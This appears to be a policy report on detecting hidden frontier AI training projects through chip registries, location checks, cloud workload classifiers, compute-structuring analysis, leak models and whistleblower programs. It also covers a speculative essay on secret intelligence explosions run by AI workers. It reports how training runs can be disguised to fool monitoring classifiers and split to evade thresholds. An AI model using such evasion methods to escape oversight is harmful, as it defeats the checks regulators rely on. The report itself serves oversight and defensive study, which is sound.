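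The smallest project would probably not need to smuggle chips. In most countries a buyer can lawfully order 100 H100-equivalents, as universities and companies routinely do. The seller would have a record of the order, but it would not look unusual. An order for 1,000 would interest the seller more but would still not prompt a legal inquiry. Even buying 10,000 can be lawful, since the European and Californian rules apply to training a model, not to owning hardware. But a buyer of that many chips with no visible business would stand out, because few organizations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips and most of those that do are well known.

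Most tracking proposals also leave out consumer graphics cards and older AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis but warn that better methods for training over slow connections will make them more useful. Older chips lack the built-in security features that some monitoring schemes rely on, and many have changed hands without any record. Weaker hardware does make a project easier to detect, because the same work takes more chips, space and electricity. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's previous-generation A100 as about a third of an H100, so a project using A100s would need about three times as many chips. This would be a serious problem for a project that needed the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but a minor one for a project that needed 100.

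### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, and owners would have to report every sale or move. CNAS proposed a limited version in 2025, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security would require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. In the Shanghai case, a registry would have contained the information that Gigabyte looked up over a weekend, and an official could have asked the Malaysian customer a year earlier to show the rack. But a registry is reliable only if its inspections are, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors allege that people there deceived auditors on site.

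Location checks need less trust in the owner. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 km away. If a server in Singapore received such a reply, the chip could not be in mainland China. CNAS suggested that the United States require foreign buyers, as a condition of purchase, to prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

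The check can establish which region a chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is being used for. It would have made the Shanghai rack much harder to hide, but it would not help find a secret cluster in a country where the same chips are legal. A chip with no outside connection could not reply. A missing reply would be only weak evidence of hiding, because chips also break, sit in storage or run in secure facilities. If 1% of 20 million chips failed to reply for such reasons, inspectors would have 200,000 chips to account for, enough to equip 20 projects with 10,000 each.

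Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking can work at any cluster size, since inspectors follow each chip individually. They consider only what is technically possible, and they acknowledge that small quantities would be easier to divert, for example in transit. Clerical errors would also make small diversions harder to detect. If one registry entry in a thousand were wrong, the errors would cover about 20,000 chips. A missing block of 100,000 H100-equivalents would stand out among these errors, and a missing 10,000 probably would too, but a missing 100 would look like another clerical error. A registry would therefore help most in detecting the two larger projects, give some chance of detecting the third, and do little to reveal the smallest unless inspectors regularly counted chips in person.

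These measures appear to remain proposals. Seven of the eight international plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. The United States still relies mainly on export licenses, which the Department of Commerce extended in November 2026 to some chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. Nanos and colleagues expected more legislation, and as of 3 December Congress was considering stricter chip controls for its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun ("Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls," December 2026). It is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce any of this. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle course more likely than either striking deals with China or enforcing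 the controls robustly.

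## Checking rented computing

A project that rents its computing has no building, power contract or chip order of its own. The cloud provider has all of these, and they look the same from outside whether or not a tenant is running a hidden project. Satellites, electricity records and sales registers are therefore of little use. But the provider knows who signed the contract, who pays the bill and how many chips are running. It learns the size of a job before the job starts and can cut off the service the same day. Whether an authority finds the project depends on what providers check and whom they must tell.

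### Identity, size and length

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists the information cloud companies already collect: name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access and device identifiers. With this, a provider can link each job to a customer and refuse anyone on a sanctions list. An unknown team with a real company and a clean record would pass, because none of this information shows what the chips are used for. It also covers only whoever signed the contract. Some customers resell computing, so the actual user may be several contracts away.

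The size and length of a rental are harder to misstate, since the provider has to reserve the chips. The provider can use them to calculate the most FLOP the customer could have performed. Even at peak speed, a hundred H100s would need 116 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. A provider can therefore rule out a large training run on a small rental without looking at any customer data, but it cannot conclude that a large rental is a training run, because the customer may be running a chatbot or simulating the weather.

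### Telling training from other work

Network traffic can also help the provider distinguish training a model from running one for users. Training creates heavy traffic between chips, which the provider can see but an outside authority cannot. A service that answers users has a steady flow of traffic in and out of the building. The provider can measure both without reading the contents.

Power use can also help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, known as inference. Inference takes only a forward pass, in which the chips compute an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, and an update that applies the corrections. The chips in a training run also reach their peak power together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study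 of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the power supply free for additional servers, compared with about 21% for inference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a program can recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. The readings don't reveal the customer's code, data or model. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, and 867 of these were of training. The program was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. More detailed monitoring tools exist, but one that they describe makes the monitored work take at least 13 times as long.

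With a 3% error rate, an innocent customer would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm after 100 jobs if the provider judged each job separately and the errors were independent. The provider would have to look for customers who are flagged repeatedly. That would remove random errors, but it would still flag a customer whose ordinary work always resembles training.

Disguise makes the test harder. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, each time testing the classifier on a family it had not seen in training. Accuracy averaged 92% but fell below 90% for five families and to 43% for the hardest. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current entering a single H200 chip with an external probe, whose readings the operator cannot falsify through software. They separated training, inference and non-AI work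 with 97% accuracy. They also tried four disguises, testing a detector on each one after training it only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

Disguising a training run also slows it, by between 28% and 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. A disguised project would therefore have to rent 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time, and the larger or longer rental would help the provider detect it.

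These results come from very small laboratory tests. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, while the smallest of the four test cases has a hundred. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) points out that conditions are most favorable when a classifier monitors the same chip it was fitted on. Rahman and Tajdari's program, however, stayed above 90% accurate when it moved from one type of data-center chip to another. There is less evidence for whole buildings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for spotting a training run in a data center's total power draw, but tests it only on simulated data because no real measurements were available.

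This kind of monitoring works better on rented chips than on chips a project owns, because a tenant controls the software it runs but not the underlying system that takes the readings. An owner controls both, so Rahman and Tajdari's method would work on an owner's chips only if the hardware prevented tampering.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer was training a model, not what the model was for or whether the customer had permission. Most customers who train models are doing nothing wrong.

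### Adding up split workloads

A developer may try to get around a compute threshold by splitting a workload so that each part stays under the reporting limit. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring. They compare it to breaking up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and propose a similar remedy, which is to add the parts together.

Their method has two steps. In the first, the provider compares each job with three limits: total FLOP, FLOP per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three limits or the customer declares it to be training, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest setting the total FLOP limit at 10^24, so that the provider still detects the parts of a larger run.

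In the second step, the program adds up the computing used by all of one customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another. It also includes jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total or the average speed is too high, the program lists the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that a tenant can run extra work to confuse the provider but cannot remove the computation that training requires, so the totals will still exceed the method's limits. This is a good argument and the main reason to take the method seriously, because it shows that the method should miss few large runs. It doesn't show how many innocent customers would exceed the same limits, and any customer who rents a modern cluster with fast connections might exceed at least one.

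Seferis and Fist did not test the method on any data, so the paper reports no accuracy figure. They mention public records of cloud workloads but consider them unrepresentative of the largest training runs. Their conclusion that detection is probably feasible rests on five assumptions: that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that providers can measure what the method needs, that they can verify customers' identities, that they will share reports with one another or a regulator, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Providers do very little of this sharing today. The identity assumption matters just as much, because the program adds up each customer's jobs and would miss the total if one customer's jobs were recorded under two names.

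The last assumption determines how small a project the method could catch. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a forbidden run would take three to four years, by which time they expect the rest of the field to have moved on. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 1,000 H100s at peak speed. It would be about 100 for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about ten for the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. To catch the two smaller test cases, regulators would need to apply the method to thresholds well below California's, and far more innocent customers would exceed the speed limit.

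Seferis and Fist acknowledge several weaknesses. The method would fail if developers learned to train large models on separate clusters that hardly communicate. The limits would need regular revision because, by an estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. The method also would not detect someone removing the safety training from an open-weight model, which takes very little compute.

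### What providers must report

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who rented computing to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement carried out an executive order by President Biden, which also made developers report their own training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposal would not have covered American customers.

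For a long time, US export controls did not cover rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent the same chip in another country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would end this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

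The bureau then issued a regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a significant amount of computing to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Data centers that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or face export restrictions.

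Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance at one data center or several linked ones. US export rules measure chip speed in these points, and an H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 290 days, nearly twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. A project with 100 H100-equivalents is far below the threshold, and one with 1,000 is just above it.

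Whether the rule applies depends mostly on who the customer is, rather than on what the customer computes. It would not cover an American or European team renting 50,000 chips for a hidden project. The only exception based on use is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which need no license. To apply that exception, a provider has to know what its customer is running. The classifiers described above separate training from other work, but their published tests do not show whether they can tell one kind of training from another, so providers will probably have to rely on contracts and customers' assurances.

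The US government also receives some names directly. A separate rule from January 2026 allows case-by-case licenses to sell certain chips to China. Under that rule, exporters must give the bureau a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The text in the Federal Register also requires the receiving company to screen customers rigorously and block unauthorized remote access. The lists cover only chips sold under these licenses.

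Europe and China have no close equivalent. The EU's AI Act does not require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for internet access and several other online services, which helps the authorities identify a customer but not measure how much computing that customer used.

### Companies that rented abroad

The known cases involve Chinese companies using Nvidia chips that they could not legally import. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from one Chinese company had trained models on about 300 rented servers in Malaysia, which would be about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data center in Indonesia, equivalent to nearly 6,000 H100s.

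The providers in these cases knew their customers, and no law made them tell the United States. Reporters found out by talking to people involved and tracing the chips. The cases therefore show that restricted companies can easily rent a few thousand chips when renting is allowed, but they are weak evidence of how well a tenant could deceive a provider that was trying to detect it. The legal status of these rentals is now less clear. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments of this kind were lawful.

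Renting had become important to Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented computing entirely ("US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development", November 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the newsletter SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule took effect. At the October price of $2.74 per chip-hour, that amount would rent more than 500,000 H100s for a year.

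Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers before the rule appeared. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider can meet that condition and still have many Chinese customers. Tighter limits on renting may push some buyers toward smugglers. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips.

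### The four sizes as customers

Cloud companies do not publish how many customers rent blocks of each size, so the last column shows how many there would be for every million chips rented in blocks of that size. A million chips is about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

| H100-equivalents | Monthly rent at $2.74 per chip-hour | Shortest time to 10^24 FLOP | Customers per million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
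| 100 | $200,000 | 116 days | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | $2 million | 12 days | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | $20 million | 28 hours | 100 |
| 100,000 | $200 million | 3 hours | 10 |

A customer renting 100 chips could be a start-up, a university department or a bank. Suppose half of the 10,000 customers of this size were training models. A classifier as good as Rahman and Tajdari's would flag almost all of those 5,000, and about 150 of the others by mistake. Most of the flagged customers would be training models lawfully, so the classifier's errors would matter little by comparison. If each inquiry took two working days, about 50 inspectors could finish in a year. A government could afford that, but its inspectors would be questioning thousands of innocent customers to find perhaps one hidden project, and a team with a plausible business might well satisfy them. Smaller providers would make the work harder,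 because the assumption that fewer than ten companies matter is reasonable for the largest training runs, but many more can rent out 100 chips.

At 1,000 chips, the same calculation gives about 500 customers who are training models, few enough for inspectors to examine each one properly. A rental of this size costs $24 million a year, so inspectors could ask where the money comes from, and a new company with no product or known investors would have trouble answering. The chance of detection is low now because providers don't have to report such customers, but a reporting requirement would give inspectors a good chance of finding a secret team.

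A customer renting 10,000 chips would be comparable in size to well-known AI companies. The $216 million that Z.ai spent on computing for research would rent about 9,000 H100s for a year at October's price, and MiniMax's $141 million would rent about 6,000. A provider would know a customer of that size well. At 100,000 chips, the rent would be $2.4 billion a year, and a provider might have to build new data centers to meet the order. A tenant could not hide a project of this size from its provider, but could still mislead the provider about its purpose.

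All this assumes that the provider is independent of the project. A provider that belongs to the same group, or to a government that protects it, can keep false records. Suspicions about diverted chips at Megaspeed, a rental company, show why inspectors cannot rely on a provider's records alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could in such cases install their own devices to intercept data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use, and compare the results with the provider's declarations. They think a determined state could get around such devices for now.

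## Checking people: hiring, departures and leaks

A project with 100 H100-equivalents may leave nothing unusual in electricity records, chip sales or cloud contracts. It still needs people who know how to train a model, and those people had jobs, colleagues and often publications before they joined. Outsiders can notice that someone has left a job or stopped publishing, but usually only an insider can tell an authority what the work is for.

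### What outsiders can watch

The number of people worth watching is fairly small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper on how governments could enforce a treaty ban on some kinds of AI research, Scher (2026) puts the number of researchers who matter to the most advanced AI at thousands or tens of thousands. An intelligence agency could keep a list that long. Adding all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies would make the list useless, because it would grow to tens of millions of people.

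Suppose an agency follows 30,000 researchers, and each year 5% of them, or 1,500 people, stop publishing or leave for an employer they do not name. A hidden team of 20 would make up at most about one in 75 of these people. The others would have started companies, retired or joined firms that publish little. The agency would do better to look for groups, such as five former colleagues who all stop publishing within a few months of each other.

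Recruiting also spreads knowledge of a project beyond its own staff. If one person in three accepts an offer, a project that hires 20 people has also approached 40 who turned it down and have no obligation to it. An unknown employer offering what the leading companies pay would also make people curious. Scher suggests that financial intelligence, which traces payments, could detect such hiring. Travel restrictions on researchers suggest that a state is involved. A government that stops certain researchers from going abroad evidently thinks their knowledge is sensitive, but it might do the same to protect the trade secrets of a company that operates openly.

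A treaty would at first make all these signs harder to interpret. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Most of the people on the agency's list would then change jobs at about the same time for innocent reasons, just when a hidden project would be recruiting. Scher also proposes that inspectors review sensitive papers before publication, which would create more gaps in researchers' publication records. Once the field had settled, anyone still hiring people to train large models would be much easier to notice.

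Treaty drafters have paid more attention to getting information from insiders than to tracking job moves. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would protect whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence, but only two would monitor where researchers work.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) inferred from a lack of publications that scientists in other countries were secretly working on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. Physicists in several countries had published on fission since 1939, but according to Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, Flyorov noticed that recent American, British and German journals did not mention it. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to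 urge a Soviet uranium project.

Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States. Britain had decided to build a bomb in the late summer of 1941, and President Roosevelt approved American work that October. The first test came in July 1945, more than three years after Flyorov's letter. But Germany essentially decided against going ahead with a bomb, according to the historian David Holloway, who estimates that about 1,000 people worked on its uranium project (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The missing papers were good evidence that governments were keeping work secret, but they didn't reliably show what each one was building.

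The letter may have made no difference. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. A reviewer of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1995, also doubted that the letter would have been enough by itself. Moscow already had much stronger evidence. A British report that a bomb was feasible, passed on by a spy in London, had reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project only in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also arrived.

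Flyorov's method worked because fission was a small subject that he knew well, and almost everyone who wrote about it in the West stopped publishing at once. A hidden team of 20 would leave no visible gap among tens of thousands of AI researchers. Leading AI companies also keep many of their methods secret, so silence from their staff is normal. Scher therefore expects that reading the scientific literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear research, would help inspectors most against people who break the rules openly, such as those who publish banned work on principle.

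### A simple leak model

One formula gives a rough idea of how quickly a secret gets out as more people share it:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(people × years)

Here p is the chance that any one person, in any one year, reveals enough to expose the project, on purpose or by accident. If p is 1% and the project lasts two years, a team of 10 has an 18% chance of a leak, a team of 100 has an 87% chance, and a team of 1,000 has a nearly 100% chance. The risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 10 people keeping the secret for 20 years would run the same risk as 100 people keeping it for two.

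The 1% is an assumption. Grimes (2016) made the most elaborate attempt to measure p in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLOS ONE), aiming to show that a faked moon landing and similar plots would have come to light long ago. Grimes took three real scandals, counted the people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by then, which gives a minimum value for p.

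The three scandals were very different. PRISM, an internet surveillance program at the US National Security Agency (NSA), lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. With 30,000 people, p comes to about 4 in a million. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. With 6,700 people and 25 years, p is again about 4 in a million. The third scandal was unsound forensic work at the FBI. With 500 people and six years, p is about 2.5 in 10,000, some 60 times higher than in the other two.

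The next table applies these rates to the four project sizes over two years. The staff figures are rough. The first two match a typical company's budget, and the other two are lower because a hidden project would need no sales or support staff. The text below the table explains the 0.44% column.

| H100-equivalents | People who know | Leak chance at Grimes's lowest p (0.0004%) | At Grimes's highest p (0.025%) | At 0.44% | At 1% |
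|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.04% | 2% | 35% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 9% | 83% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 39% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At Grimes's lowest leak rate, even the largest project would almost certainly keep its secret for two years. Grimes chose that rate to be as generous as possible to the supposed conspirators, which was cautious when arguing that huge plots fail. But someone who used it to estimate the chance of detecting a project would be assuming that people hardly ever talk.

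In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes based his estimate only on secrets that came out, when nobody can count those that did not. He also argues that the three cases are too few and too different to define a typical rate. For instance, researchers described the Tuskegee study openly in medical journals, while Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal PRISM. Another philosopher, M Dentith, had objected that none of the people who exposed these scandals was a conspirator. Hagen thinks this goes too far, since all three worked inside the institutions, but agrees that Grimes should not have counted the institutions' entire staffs as conspirators.

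Studying only exposed secrets makes p look too high, while counting thousands of people who knew nothing makes it look too low, possibly by a lot. Only 28 FBI agents did the microscopic hair analysis at the center of the scandal. Putting 28 people into Grimes's formula instead of 500 raises p to 0.44% a year, a little under half the assumed 1%. Counting only the people who knew about PRISM would raise that estimate too, but nobody outside the NSA knows how many of the 30,000 staff did.

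Critics also found an error in the mathematics, which affected groups that shrink over time. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes amended the equations and said that the conclusions still held, because the paper's main results assume a constant number of people. Unlike the simple model, Grimes's formula caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people are involved. A faked moon landing with 411,000 participants therefore takes 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, compared with 1.8 years in the simple model. At Grimes's rates, the two formulas agree closely for all four team sizes in the table. At higher rates, Grimes's formula gives lower probabilities for the larger teams, such as 82% instead of 98% for 200 people at 1%.

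A leak leads to detection only if an authority believes it in time. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic work, sent his superiors several hundred letters of warning between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored them. Beria's distrust of the British report had the same effect. If only half of all leaks reached and convinced an authority in time, the rate of useful leaks would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detecting a team of 100 over two years from 87% to 63%.

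### Loyal cells, companies and states

The value of p varies between hidden projects. It may be very low for a group of close friends or fellow believers, who chose one another and have no employer to resent. But they can still make mistakes and are unlikely to have professional security. Scher expects rogue academics and other poorly funded groups to progress slowly if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach.

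Company staff are more likely to talk. They can resign, join a competitor or go to a journalist, and in many countries the law gives some protection to people who report wrongdoing. Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret AI project may talk because they themselves are afraid of superintelligence. But the organizers would avoid recruiting people with that fear, so their staff would probably be less likely to talk than AI researchers in general.

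To prevent leaks, a state can punish its staff and their families and control whom they meet. The Soviet bomb project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, including miners and construction workers. Yet Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), writes that the United States had very little information about its progress in the late 1940s. Even if only 1,000 people had understood the project as a whole, a 1% annual chance of each person leaking would have produced about ten leaks a year. Either the chance was far lower, or the leaks never reached Washington. States can still fail to keep secrets, however. Britain's bomb report was finished in July 1941 and was in Moscow by October, because a British official with access to it was working for the Soviet Union.

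If p varies between projects, a detector who puts an average p into the formula will be too confident that a leak will occur. Suppose half of all 100-person projects have a p of 2% and the other half have a p of zero. The average p is 1%, which gives an 87% chance of a leak within two years. The actual average chance is 49%, because half the projects never leak.

### Whistleblower programs

An authority can try to raise p by making it safer and more rewarding to talk. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers picked at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were insiders, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have at least partly moral motives. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67%, and four whistleblowers received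 death threats.

Whistleblowing can also be slow. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organization, while more than 80% of the final reports went outside. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. A hidden project that took one year would often finish before an outsider heard of it.

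Beri and Baker admit that their sample contains only successful and famous cases. Of these, 73% took place in the United States, and the median organization had about 38,000 employees. The sample is therefore weak evidence about a secret team of 20 people, or about a state that jails people who talk.

They recommend protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, letting them report anonymously, and paying them a share of any fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering a share of the fine would work well against a large company, but a bankrupt secret team or a foreign government would probably pay no fine, so an authority looking for hidden projects would have to fund fixed rewards itself. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which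 may matter more than money to someone in a police state.

Baker and colleagues warn that a government might block or alter messages from its own staff. They propose that inspectors meet all the relevant employees in person, for the same length of time, so that the employer cannot tell who had something to report. Inspectors could also compare staff lists with publication records and social media, and test whether the people presented to them know what their jobs require. These checks would help at declared organizations but would not reach people whose employer is unknown to inspectors.

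### Finding secret research under a treaty

Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, eight of which deal with hidden projects. Scher ranks these eight by priority after informally weighing costs against benefits, but doesn't score them.

| Order | Measure | Precedent | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whistleblower channels | US financial regulation | Easy to set up, probably among the most effective |
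| 2 | Intelligence on known high-risk people and organizations | Ordinary intelligence work | Easy to set up, probably among the most effective |
| 3 | Intelligence to find unknown suspects | Searches for secret weapons programs | Harder for AI, which leaves a smaller physical footprint |
| 4 | Interviews with researchers and officials | Chemical Weapons Convention | Easy to set up |
| 5 | International search warrants | Chemical Weapons Convention | No state has yet used the convention's short-notice inspections |
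| 6 | Leaders' orders not to take part | A 1973 CIA directive | Useful, but not really verification |
| 7 | Lie detectors | Screening at the CIA and NSA | Unproven, but could prompt further inquiry |
| 8 | Sting operations | Drug and terrorism cases | Could catch willing recruits and chip owners |

The order is one researcher's judgment, and no experiment supports it. Putting the cheapest and oldest methods first seems plausible, because they need no new technology and do not depend on a project's size.

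Scher's main doubt is about small clusters. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Researchers can therefore test many ideas without being detected, although they need more chips to learn which ideas work at scale. AI systems that do research on their own would further weaken the signals that come from people. Scher is unsure whether governments could verify a research ban at all.

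The measures would also mostly affect innocent people. Interviewing 30,000 researchers once a year, for two working days each, would take about 270 inspectors. If a lie detector wrongly flagged 5% of the researchers, 1,500 people would come under suspicion because of a project that might not exist. Scher warns that governments could use such powers to repress political opposition, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. Other measures on the list, meant for declared organizations, include software that records what researchers do on their work computers and secure workplaces that ban personal devices.

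Whistleblower channels are the least intrusive option because they don't require watching people who have done nothing wrong. Heavier surveillance could make these channels less useful, since researchers who see inspectors as a threat are less likely to confide in them. An authority that has only limited trust among researchers should probably start by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, and question people only when something else has raised a suspicion.

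### A team inside a known lab

A small group at a leading AI company could run a project that the authorities, the public and most of their colleagues don't know about. The project would need no new chips, power or hires. Suppose the company has 500,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden project with up to 1,000 of them would use at most 0.2% of the total, and one with 10,000 would use 2%. A project with 100,000 would use 20%, and other teams would ask where the chips had gone.

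*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI development will become easier to keep secret. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. According to the essay, a handful of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which answers the usual objection that the work would take hundreds of people, too many to keep a secret. The AI workers cannot resign, go home or call a journalist, and the company can monitor everything they do. Employees outside the group would know much less about the company's real progress than they do today.

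In the leak model, if each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, using AI workers to cut a team from 200 people to 20 would lower the chance of a leak over two years from 98% to 33%. If AI workers also cut the time to six months, the chance would fall to about 10%. Companies can't yet replace staff on this scale, since AI agents still fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's November tests.

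The essay is speculative, as its title indicates, and calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". It lists several objections: companies may need customer feedback to train powerful models, investors pay for visible growth, and foreign intelligence services would probably find out. The essay treats none of these as decisive. A company could keep selling weaker models, and a government that wanted the project could pay for it.

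One reader replied that a sudden jump in ability is unlikely, and that only the largest companies could produce one. If so, detection would be easier, because governments would have only a few known firms to police instead of having to search the world for an unknown team. Putting inspectors inside three or four companies mostly requires legal authority and money. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and proposes similar auditors for AI companies.

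AI workers may also help those auditors because they leave a record of their instructions and output, if the company keeps it, while human colleagues can make agreements in unrecorded conversations. Scher considers automated review of such material, including code and the text that models produce, the best way to monitor declared organizations, since a person need look only at what the program flags. But an outside inspector would have to know that the review covered all the company's code and all its chips, and Scher expects that to be difficult to prove. Signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way would be easy to obtain, but Scher thinks they would not stop a competent deceiver.

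The essay argues that the public probably would not believe an employee who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. Another reader replied that the employee would need proof, such as samples of the models' research, logs of their work or a large amount of internal correspondence. A regulator could help by publishing in advance what evidence it would accept and whom to contact. Potential whistleblowers would then know what to look for, and would not have to persuade the public first.

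## Checking data, borrowed models and signs of use

Pre-training text gives authorities little help in finding a hidden team, because anyone can download enough of it for most projects. They have a better chance when the team buys data or copies another company's model, because someone outside the team then has a record of it.

### Gathering training text

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a fixed amount of compute goes furthest when a model trains on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives a simple estimate:

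tokens = √(FLOP ÷ 0.3)

One of the largest open collections is RedPajama-V2, which the company Together AI released in 2023. It holds about 30 trillion tokens of filtered web text.

| H100-equivalents | Final run possible in 290 days | Text needed | Share of RedPajama-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 trillion tokens | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 5.8 trillion | 19% |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 61% |
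| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 58 trillion | 190% |

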